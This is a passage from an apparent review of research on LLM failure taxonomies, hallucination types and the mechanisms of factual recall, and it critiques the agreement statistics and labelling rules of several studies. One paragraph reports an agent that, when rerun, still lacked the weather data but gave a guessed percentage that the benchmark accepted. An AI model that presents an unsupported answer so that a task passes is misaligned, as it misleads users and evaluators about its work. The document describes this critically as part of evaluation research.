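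| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow from its premises | 4 | 23 | 0.211 |
| Referential | An agent refers to something absent from earlier steps | 3 | 21 | 0.176 |

Badave and colleagues attribute the gap to context, saying that scope, procedural and factual errors need only local evidence, whereas logical and referential errors require reasoning across steps. But by their own definitions, only factual errors can be recognised from a single step. A reader has to know the prescribed workflow to recognise a procedural error, and each agent's role as well to recognise a scope error. Procedural and scope errors need the most context, yet they have the highest kappas.

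Rarity is a better explanation, but only a partial one. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a run contained a referential error in 90.7% of runs, more often than for any other error type, mostly because neither found one. But in the 24 runs where at least one of them found a referential error, both found one in only 3. For scope errors, both found one in 33 of 58 such runs.

The judge's prompt may also have contributed, as it did with Compositional Collapse. It defines a referential error as a reference to something that doesn't exist, while the taxonomy also includes references to real things that appear in no earlier step. But the prompt also redefines a scope error as answering a different question, and scope has the highest kappa.

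Nobody measured agreement between two human reviewers, so the low figures could be due to unclear categories or a poor judge. The higher figures may be slightly inflated, because each file the reviewers received included the judge's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first.

There is some further evidence that scope errors are a real category. On the same 42 questions, reviewers found them in 18 runs by one model configuration and in only 2 by another. Labelling habits wouldn't easily produce such a difference, unless different reviewers handled the two configurations. The label probably reflects a real difference in how the two configurations behave.

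### Labels that depend on the outcome

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three annotators, who could see the taxonomy as they worked, labelled each of 200 failed debates. Their agreement was 0.82 for the taxonomy's six broad categories and 0.73 for its fine ones.

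These figures are Jaccard scores, not kappas. A Jaccard score is the number of labels two annotators share, divided by the number of distinct labels either used. If one chooses recovery, consensus and reasoning and the other chooses recovery, consensus and coordination, they share two of four labels and score 0.5.

The published agreement score of 0.82 is not corrected for chance, which matters because some labels apply to almost every debate. Automatic labelling found a recovery failure in 94.9% of all 3,211 failed debates and a consensus failure in 83.4%. Two annotators who assigned the broad categories at random, at these rates, would score about 0.53. If the 0.82 is an average over pairs of annotators, correcting it for chance as kappa does gives roughly 0.62.

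A recovery failure occurs when the group doesn't detect or repair an error, or doesn't keep a better answer, despite having the chance. Almost any debate that reaches a wrong answer after several rounds fits that description, so the high frequency of recovery failures is little help in identifying what went wrong.

The definitions also overlap. In an "anchor-driven recovery failure", the group stays attached to an earlier wrong answer. In "anchor-driven lock-in", a consensus failure, an early answer sets the course of the debate and later rounds don't change it. An annotator could hardly tell these apart. Recovery and consensus failures appeared together in 78.6% of failed debates, but this is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems, because two labels this common would have to appear together in at least 78.2%.

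Information about the outcome probably influenced the labels. The prompt for labelling failed debates presupposed a failure, whereas the model that labelled 500 successful debates wasn't told how they had ended. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking the answer, appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A model also labelled 304 other debates, half of them correct, without being told the outcomes. It found premature consensus about as often in the correct debates as in the incorrect ones. This sample used stricter conditions and compared debates on the same questions, so hindsight may not be the only reason the results differ. But if premature consensus is just as common when agents are right, it can't explain much about why they fail.

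### Categories proposed by a language model

Language models helped build the taxonomy of communication failures. The researchers chose the six broad categories themselves. A model then summarised each failed debate, wrote short tags for what had gone wrong, and proposed five or six labels within each category from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers removed redundant labels. Later steps grouped the tags that didn't fit any label and subdivided any label with more than 600 entries. The number of types therefore depends on these settings as well as on the debates, much as the limit of 25 categories constrained ErrorAtlas.

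The researchers also asked people to describe errors in their own words before seeing the taxonomy, and 98.1% of these errors fitted one of the broad categories. This is limited support for the taxonomy, because the researchers did the matching and categories such as "reasoning" and "communication" exclude few errors. Samples of only 50 debates also contained all six broad categories and every label at the next level down. The labels are therefore common, but they could be just as common if their boundaries were arbitrary.

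A more informative test would be to have models build the taxonomy repeatedly from different debates, without a target number of labels, and check whether the category boundaries stayed the same.

### Taxonomies that seem to converge

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, the review that treats convergence between taxonomies as evidence of validity, also uses MAST as an example. The review argues that MAST's three groups map closely onto two of its own clusters, multi-agent coordination and measurement validity. But MAST is one of the papers it grouped to form the clusters, and the only empirical study cited in its section on coordination. Because the coordination cluster was built largely from MAST, the two were almost certain to match.

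The match with measurement validity seems to depend on the word "verification", which in MAST refers to agents checking their work. The measurement validity cluster concerns whether benchmarks measure what researchers think they measure, for example whether the solutions have leaked into the test material. An agent that approves a faulty program has little in common with a benchmark that rewards memorised answers.

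The review has a better example in tool use, where two schemes that appear to have been developed separately, one with seven types of error and one with four, overlap substantially. But a tool call consists of a tool's name, its arguments and an output, so any detailed scheme will probably have categories for mistakes in each. FRANK's categories follow the parts of a sentence in the same way. The two tool-use schemes could overlap because researchers agree about the parts of a tool call, even if they haven't found separate causes of error.

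Later papers that reuse MAST's labels aren't independent support for its categories, and they don't always keep the original meanings. Luan and colleagues took a category derived from two forms of inter-agent misalignment and extended it to cover software errors such as timeouts. MAST's mode 2.4 is withholding information, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, links hallucination to three modes: resetting the conversation, drifting from the task, and a mismatch between reasoning and action.

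Researchers who start from a different question also divide failures differently. *MASLab* (2025) separates wrong answers from outputs in the wrong format. In one case, selected because it was an outlier, format errors caused 53% of failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. MAST has no mode specifically for format errors. Another scheme, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes to Greyling, sorts failures by which part of the surrounding software an engineer should repair. On Dupré's view all of these classifications could be legitimate, but they don't converge, so none gains support from agreement with the others.

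### Whether the type predicts the repair

If failure modes had different causes, some repairs should work better on one mode than on another. Luan and colleagues tried three general methods on their 536 failures, with up to three attempts each. One simply ran the task again. Another showed the system its earlier answer and asked it to reflect on possible mistakes, and the third gave it generic advice from a critic. The published rates correspond to these numbers of repaired runs:

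| Primary category | Failures | Rerun | Self-reflection | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated task constraint | 125 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 69 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 203 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Inconsistent plan, action and outcome | 139 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 536 | 37 | 23 | 20 |

The critic repaired more failures than a plain rerun in only one category, repeated or stalled progress, where it repaired four and the rerun repaired three. Such small differences are no evidence that the category predicts which method will work. Uncertainty about the primary labels could also hide a real pattern.

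When an agent fails a task but passes on a rerun, the original problem may remain. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The agent first failed because it couldn't obtain the weather observations. On a rerun, it still lacked them but answered 30%, with a note that it was relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. Across reruns of the failed tasks from the start, a judge model found the original failure again in only 68.0% of attempts.

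A more targeted method did much better. It monitored a run for symptoms of the four categories, returned to the suspicious step, and gave the agent a description of its symptoms and the evidence for them. One attempt repaired 108 of the 536 failures, or 20.15%. Returning to a random step with a generic instruction repaired 20 failures. Information about a specific failure evidently helps, but the method changed both the step and the instruction, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these separately. Finding the right step may account for most of the gain. To isolate the value of the category, they would have to return to the same step and give the agent the right category, a wrong one or none.

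In the debates, changes to the system often affected categories that they didn't seem to target. Retrieval lowered the failure rate on two question-answering benchmarks from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also made premature consensus less common, although it supplies evidence and doesn't change how agents reach agreement. Many failures labelled as consensus problems may therefore have begun with missing information. A supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce the total number of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends a different intervention for each type of error, but the researchers tested only whether they could predict the errors, not whether the interventions would prevent them.

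Failure modes are useful for describing what agents do, and scope errors may reflect a real difference between models. For most other modes, there is stronger evidence that people can locate the faulty step than that developers can tell from the fault's name how to repair it.

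## Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

MAST's failure modes and FRANK's error types both describe what people can read in a model's output. Many researchers care more about whether a model answers wrongly because its weights lack the fact or because it fails to use a fact they contain. Readers can't tell which from the wrong answer alone. The remedies should differ, since a missing fact has to come from a document or further training, while a different prompt might bring out an unused one. Researchers can't look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so they ask the model again in various ways and infer from its answers what the weights contain.

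### Six answers to one question

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, put factual questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected six short answers to each question from each model: one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and five random samples. They concluded that the model lacked the fact if none of the six matched the reference answer and that it had the fact if all six did. They left out questions with some right and some wrong answers. When the model had the fact, they asked again with different text around the question and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

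They changed the surrounding text in four ways: telling the model to be factual and precise, putting the request in the voice of an invented character, describing a weak student taking a hard test, or beginning with wrong answers to other questions. The models then erred on 4% to 24% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times. They erred most often after seeing wrong answers, but still erred on 4% to 12% when told to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal at first, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because that prompt also contained only one worked example, while the original had three.

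Simhi and colleagues tested whether the distinction helps in correcting errors by adding a sentence that asked for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". The added sentence corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors from missing knowledge.

The gap is large, but much of it follows from how the questions were chosen. An error despite knowledge is by definition one that appeared when the prompt changed, so another change could easily reverse it. Another change is less likely to correct an answer that a model got wrong six times out of six. Other wordings of the added sentence worked just as well, so it is unclear whether the request for accuracy mattered or any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

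Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tried a repair that works on the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity behind correct answers (F) and behind wrong ones (H), and then shifted the model's activity h in the direction of the difference:

h′ = h + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the shift. They reasoned that such a shift adds no facts, so it can only help a model that already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but they computed a separate shift for each type of error, so a less suitable shift could explain part of the difference. And if the reasoning is right, the 5% to 7% must be lucky guesses or facts that the six answers failed to reveal.

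The six answers can miss knowledge that a model has. *HACK* reports that fewer than 6% of questions fell between always right and never right, but this small share may not justify leaving them out, because the random samples used a temperature of 0.5. That setting squares each option's probability and rescales, which makes the most probable answers even more likely. Suppose a model would normally give a one-word answer correctly 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of right answers falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%. The greedy answer is wrong, and about 74% of the time all five samples are wrong too, so the test would record the fact as missing even though the model normally gets it right 20% of the time.

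### Three labels from one rule

Hazel Kim and colleagues state the distinction as a formal rule in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* The researchers surveyed for that paper ranked this distinction first. Kim and colleagues also want to separate hallucinations, which they define as confident errors, from answers in which a model admits uncertainty. Of the 24 researchers surveyed, 23 agreed with separating the two, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

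An audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, found a similar gap. Of these papers, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error. The published coding implies that 48 of the papers found outside knowledge or retraining at least partly necessary. In 41 of these, the researchers had not tested whether rephrasing the question would remove the errors, or the test did not apply.

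The rule begins with a question that the model gets wrong under the original prompt. Researchers then ask it again under a set of other conditions, which may change the wording, the instructions or the sampling settings but may not add hints. The question gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never answers correctly, but expresses uncertainty under at least one condition.
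- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer under every condition and never expresses uncertainty.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily say "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. For Kim and colleagues, a semantic illusion shows that the model can access the relevant knowledge, while a confabulation suggests that the knowledge is absent or inaccessible.

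They applied the rule to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from two standard factual datasets. They combined 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions and five sampling settings, for up to 450 ways of asking it. With ten paraphrases, the rule classified 62% of the wrongly answered questions as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty.

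### What the labels depend on

Ten paraphrases seem to be enough for fairly stable labels. The labels from ten agreed with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, though this slightly overstates the agreement because the ten were among the 30. Llama's answers had identical wording across sampling settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

Labels that are stable under one set of paraphrases may change under a different or larger set. If a model gets a question right on 10% of possible rephrasings, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time and 30 attempts only 4% of the time. So the same question can be labelled a confabulation in a study with few paraphrases and a semantic illusion in one with many. Adding paraphrases can't change the label in the other direction, because one correct answer is enough to make it a semantic illusion.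 Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, and describe the labels as diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of the model.

The rule also makes it easy to mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. If a model picked one of the seven continents at random each time it was asked where a river was, it would be right at least once in ten attempts 79% of the time, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. Guessing is a realistic worry because, for a typical illusion, the model answered only four or five of the 30 paraphrases correctly. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the answer by comparing the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after the original question and after each paraphrase. The average difference was close to zero, which rules out systematic hints but not lucky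 guesses.

The instructions affect the labels even more than the number of paraphrases does. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the labels and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, although the models' weights were unchanged. Most of what had looked like confident error apparently occurred because the models had not been invited to decline.

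A single admission of uncertainty is enough to change the label. Suppose a model confidently gives the wrong year to the original question and to nearly all of its variants, but says "I don't know" once. Under the rule, the model has expressed uncertainty, so its original answer is not a hallucination, even though it was wrong and gave the user no warning. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of hallucination as confident error. It would be more natural to label each answer by its own confidence and to report separately how the model answers when researchers ask again.

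### Do the labels predict the repair?

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. With the extra invitation to admit uncertainty, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

Uncertainty-based detectors showed no comparable gap at first, missing 35.6% of illusions and 34.2% of confabulations. They missed 50.4% of the confabulations that remained after the invitation to say "I don't know", but those made up only 4% of the labels, and the detectors' results varied widely.

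Kim and colleagues conclude that the labels predict which repairs will work and don't merely restate the definition of confabulation. A critic could call the repair result circular, because if a confabulation is an error that survives every change of prompt, changing the prompt shouldn't fix it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The gap also appeared for methods that do no paraphrasing and act on the model's internal states or on how it selects tokens.

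The reply answers the literal charge, but a statistical version of it remains. The labels sort questions partly by how often the model gets them right after a small change. Asking the question once more in a randomly chosen paraphrase would correct a typical illusion 13% to 17% of the time (the median shares of paraphrases that worked for the two models) and would never correct a confabulation. A method that only made small random changes would therefore show a gap too, even if it had no access to the paraphrases. The observed gap is larger, at about 26 percentage points, so the better methods probably do more than that. How much more is hard to say, because the mean share of paraphrases that correct an illusion may be higher than the median.

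A better way to test whether information was missing is to supply it. Methods that add outside knowledge were the only group to correct confabulations at a clearly useful rate, about 20%, which gives the theory some support. But they corrected fewer confabulations than illusions, although a model that has just received the right answer should be able to repeat it in either case. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added text may not have contained the fact the model needed. Testing this would require separating the cases in which the text included the answer from those in which it didn't. If confabulations persisted even when the text included the answer, missing knowledge could not be the whole explanation.

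### Incompatible senses of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" already had a different meaning in research on language models. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for arbitrary errors and exclude misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues include those misconceptions, provided the model never answers the question correctly or admits doubt. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

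The year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize, 1911, shows the difference. Suppose that three models all answer "1903" at first, and that researchers then ask them again many times, with and without rephrasing:

| Later answers | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1903 | Missing knowledge | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Sometimes 1911, sometimes 1903 | Left out | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
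| A different wrong year each time | Missing knowledge | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The definitions agree only in the last row. In Farquhar and colleagues' own example, about the drug sotorasib, the model is sometimes right, so the example belongs in the middle row and would be a semantic illusion under the newer rule.

Other researchers merge the two meanings. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. That fits the last row of the table but not the first, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A developer might read in one paper that semantic entropy detects confabulations and in another that correcting them requires outside knowledge, and so build a system that looks up a document whenever semantic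 entropy is high. That system would not help the model that always answers 1903, because its semantic entropy is low.

### Sorting errors by what would catch them

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by the detector that should catch them and avoids claims about knowledge. Its two axes are whether the model gives the same answer each time and how much probability it assigns to the words of the answer. The three kinds of detector are a consistency check such as semantic entropy, a score based on those probabilities, and a judge model that assesses whether the answer is true.

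| | Answers vary | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Drift: consistency check or judge | Entrenched: only a judge, ideally from another developer |
| **Low probability** | Confabulation: any of the three | Knotted: probability score or judge |

"Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, which doesn't require a low probability. A model that always answers 1903 has an entrenched error if it assigns that year a high probability and a knotted one if it doesn't.

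The table follows almost directly from what each detector measures, so Chauhan looked for outside evidence on three models. Unanswerable questions should produce entrenched errors, because a model can invent an answer and repeat it. Between 62% and 72% of the answers fell in that cell. For two of the models, though, the chosen consistency measure gave every answer the same score, so none of their answers could have been classed as "vary".

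Questions about well-known subjects should also produce entrenched errors, and 53% to 87% of the answers fell in that cell. But these figures appear to include correct answers, since the total is 45 for every model. A correct answer about a famous person will usually be stable and probable too, so it would land in the same cell. In two of the three models, the results for well-known subjects also didn't differ clearly from those for moderately popular ones.

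The boundaries between cells also depend on the data, because Chauhan set them separately for each model and dataset, at the values that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Computing the boundaries on different parts of the same data changed the share of answers in a cell by up to 12.4 percentage points. The scheme can still help someone choosing a detector, who may care more about which errors the detector will miss than about where they come from. On unanswerable questions, a detector can miss nearly all of the errors, and 13 of 15 detectors did worse than guessing on GPT-4o.

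There is better evidence that stable and unstable errors differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which by definition don't vary.

The result for probes is more telling, because probes need only a single answer and so nothing in the definition requires them to do worse on self-consistent errors. They did worse anyway when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, with equal numbers of each type of error. AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 for errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 for those that didn't. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also reports a weak trace of such patterns in hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.68 for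 predicting from them whether a model is consistently wrong or switches between two answers.

Model size also affects the two types differently. In two families of models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Some inconsistent errors may have become self-consistent as others disappeared, so larger models aren't necessarily repeating the mistakes of smaller ones. Widespread misconceptions in the training data don't seem to be the main source of self-consistent errors, because a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a smaller Qwen model consistently got wrong.

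However, a stable answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, and a model that answers 1903 sixteen times may still answer 1911 when someone rephrases the question.

### Facts that surface in one context and not another

The experiments on missing knowledge described above used small models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They drew a different line between having a fact and being able to use it. Each question got eight answers, and its grade g was the share of correct answers among those that a judge model could mark as right or wrong. They used two rules:

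- The model **encodes** a fact if g > 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that first show it the text leading up to the fact in the original article.
- The model **knows** a fact if g > 0.5 on all four plain questions about it, two in each direction.

Whether a model answers correctly can depend on the direction of the question. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but get it wrong when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

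By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, 85% of the facts were not encoded. So the balance between the two types depends heavily on the model, and for strong models most errors about Wikipedia facts may come from failed recall.

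The same fact can easily get different labels under the three tests, even when the model's behavior is the same. For example, a model might always say correctly where Oasis first played but never name the band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. If Simhi and colleagues asked only where Oasis first played, they would conclude that the model has the fact. Kim and colleagues, starting from the Boardwalk question, would call the model's answer a confabulation, because the reversed question has a different answer and so isn't a paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues would probably classify the fact as encoded but not known.

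Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it didn't encode. One weakness of this comparison is that a model has already got an encoded fact right somewhere, so it's more likely to get that fact right again. Reasoning may also let a model work out some answers from other facts, although the questions were chosen not to need several steps.

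Two other findings don't follow from the definitions. Rare facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, and it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts. Most models also had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none had noticeably more trouble when they could pick it from a list. A model that lacked the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk should fail in both formats. One would expect this pattern if the fact were present but hard to retrieve.

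The evidence is therefore much stronger for unused knowledge than for missing knowledge. When a model reliably gives the right answer in one context and a wrong one in another, its weights must contain something that supports the right answer, and such failures follow regular patterns. Researchers classify knowledge as missing when their questions fail to elicit it, so fewer facts count as missing as they try more ways of asking. Even repeating a question endlessly might not elicit what a model knows, since *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a case in which a model's internal scores favoured the correct answer perfectly although the model was very unlikely ever to produce it. Some facts must still be absent, such as the result of an election held after training ended. Researchers could use such facts to measure how often each test correctly reports missing knowledge.

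## Failed recall and wrong selection inside the model

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show whether it is able to produce a fact, but not which part of its computation went wrong when it failed. Researchers look for that part by tracing how the model processes the question, layer by layer. They first studied correct answers, because a failure is easier to locate once the normal process is known.

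### How a model recalls a fact

A layer of a language model has two main parts. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps:

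1. MLPs in the early layers enrich the subject, which means that they add facts about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", forward to the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

These models process text from left to right, so the first step can't depend on words that come after the subject. The hidden state for Beats Music may contain information about its founders and products as well as its owner, and the model has to select among these later.

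Geva and colleagues tested the steps by disabling them. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before the answer is extracted. In GPT-2, disabling the early MLPs cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's hidden state by about 88%, while disabling early attention cut it by less than 30%.

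The account covers only questions that the models answered correctly, and attention visibly extracted the answer in only about 70% of them. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also complicates the third step, because it reports that some attention heads respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. Such a head might raise the probability of many cities whenever the prompt is about a birthplace. This helps to explain why wrong answers are so often of the right type.

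### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* that a fault in either enrichment or extraction would produce a wrong answer. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. These models have 6 to 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

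Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to find the faulty step. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to intermediate results, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at every layer. They applied it to the MLP output at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they called the error an extraction failure, on the grounds that the model had retrieved the answer and then selected another. If not, they called it an enrichment failure.

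| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-J may have so many enrichment failures because the logit lens is less accurate on its intermediate layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only an approximation, particularly in early layers. They suggest the cause is a lack of general knowledge, but GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia on the questions they kept for each model. The shares are also a poor guide to newer models. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that failed recall accounted for a growing fraction of errors as the models got larger, and the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to encode only 23% of the facts.

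The 1% cut-off is more lenient than it looks, because the right answer has to meet it at only one layer. If the answer's rank were random and independent at each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% (320 tokens) at least once 28% of the time. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but a common answer such as "English" could plausibly meet the cut-off for a subject the model knows nothing about.

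Two of the six examples in the paper are also doubtful. Llama-2 answered that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia, and Yu and colleagues count this as an extraction failure because their dataset gives Germany, though Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. In the other example, the model had to complete a sentence about a publication that ended "is formed in", and it wrote "April". This counts as an enrichment failure because the expected answer was Ukraine, though a month is a reasonable continuation.

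### Patching and the outside features

Yu and colleagues then checked the two mechanisms with causal patching, which takes three runs per question. In the first run they saved the model's internal activity and measured its preference for the wrong answer o′ over the right answer o:

y = log [p(o′) / p(o)].

In the second run, they added random noise to the subject's tokens and used only the noise samples that weakened this preference. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one module's activity from the first run to measure how much that module alone brought back the error. MLPs in the lower layers had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and attention in the upper layers had the largest effect on extraction failures.

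This is the paper's best evidence for two mechanisms, since the cut-off doesn't directly guarantee the result for attention. But the noise seems to have rarely corrected the answer. It lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. With natural logarithms, a y of 2.3 means the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable as the right one. The noise may mostly have blurred the subject, which would weaken any preference.

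To make sure that the division wasn't "a fabricated dichotomy", Yu and colleagues compared the two types on features that they had not used to define them:

| Feature | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that failed to correct the error | 0.86 | 0.45 |
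| Uncertainty (entropy of the next token) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

They describe these features as external, but all of them come from the model's own vectors and probabilities. Association, for instance, is the inner product of the model's vectors for the two words before the first layer. The uncertainty figures contradict the paper's text, which states that the models were less certain when enrichment failed. The difference in the third row is large and more persuasive. But if the right answer already ranks high inside the model, a small disturbance should be enough to change the model's answer, so the same difference would appear even if errors varied only by degree.

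A repair that worked on one type and not the other would be better evidence for the distinction. Yu and colleagues propose a repair that treats both at once, training the model to strengthen the right answer in its MLP outputs and weaken the wrong one in its attention outputs. On reworded questions that Llama-2 had originally got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6%, against 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the training adjusted MLPs in layers 20 to 25 of 32, well above the early layers they blame for enrichment failures, so its success does little to confirm their diagnosis.

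### Errors that depend on the subject

A second scheme sorts errors by whether the wrong answer depends on the subject of the question, regardless of whether the right answer ever appeared. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

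For each question, they stopped the last token from attending to the person's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If an outcome has probability p before the blocking and q after it, and m is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

The divergence is 0 when nothing changes and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, when the two distributions share no outcomes. Cheang and colleagues used the average shift for correct answers as their cut-off. They called errors with shifts above it associated hallucinations and those with shifts below it unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA-3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

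They illustrate the idea with the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which should end with Honolulu. Their data contain no birthplaces, so the probabilities here are invented:

| Model's answer | Before blocking | After blocking | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Chicago 60%, Honolulu 30%, others 10% | Chicago 5%, Honolulu 1%, others 94% | 0.42 |
| Tokyo | Tokyo 10%, Honolulu 2%, others 88% | Tokyo 8%, Honolulu 1%, others 91% | 0.002 |

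If the average shift for correct answers were 0.30, Chicago would be an associated error and Tokyo an unassociated one. Someone who knows that Obama lived in Chicago might guess this from the answers alone. But if a model gave Chicago as the birthplace of almost anyone, the same answer would be an unassociated error.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA-3:

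| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The pattern for Mistral was similar. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave figures of 0.62 and 0.84 for LLaMA-3, so consistency checks have the same weakness.

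They also trained the models to decline questions. They took 1,000 errors of one type, replaced the answers with refusals, and added 1,000 correct answers unchanged. LLaMA-3 refused 82% of new questions of the same type when trained on unassociated errors, but only 33% when trained on associated errors.

Associated and unassociated errors also differed sharply in the popularity of their subjects, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA-3's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 14% were associated errors.

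### What the labelling rule guarantees

Some of these results follow from how Cheang and colleagues assigned the labels. They defined unassociated errors as those where attention from the subject has a weak effect, so it's no surprise that a probe on that attention finds them easily.

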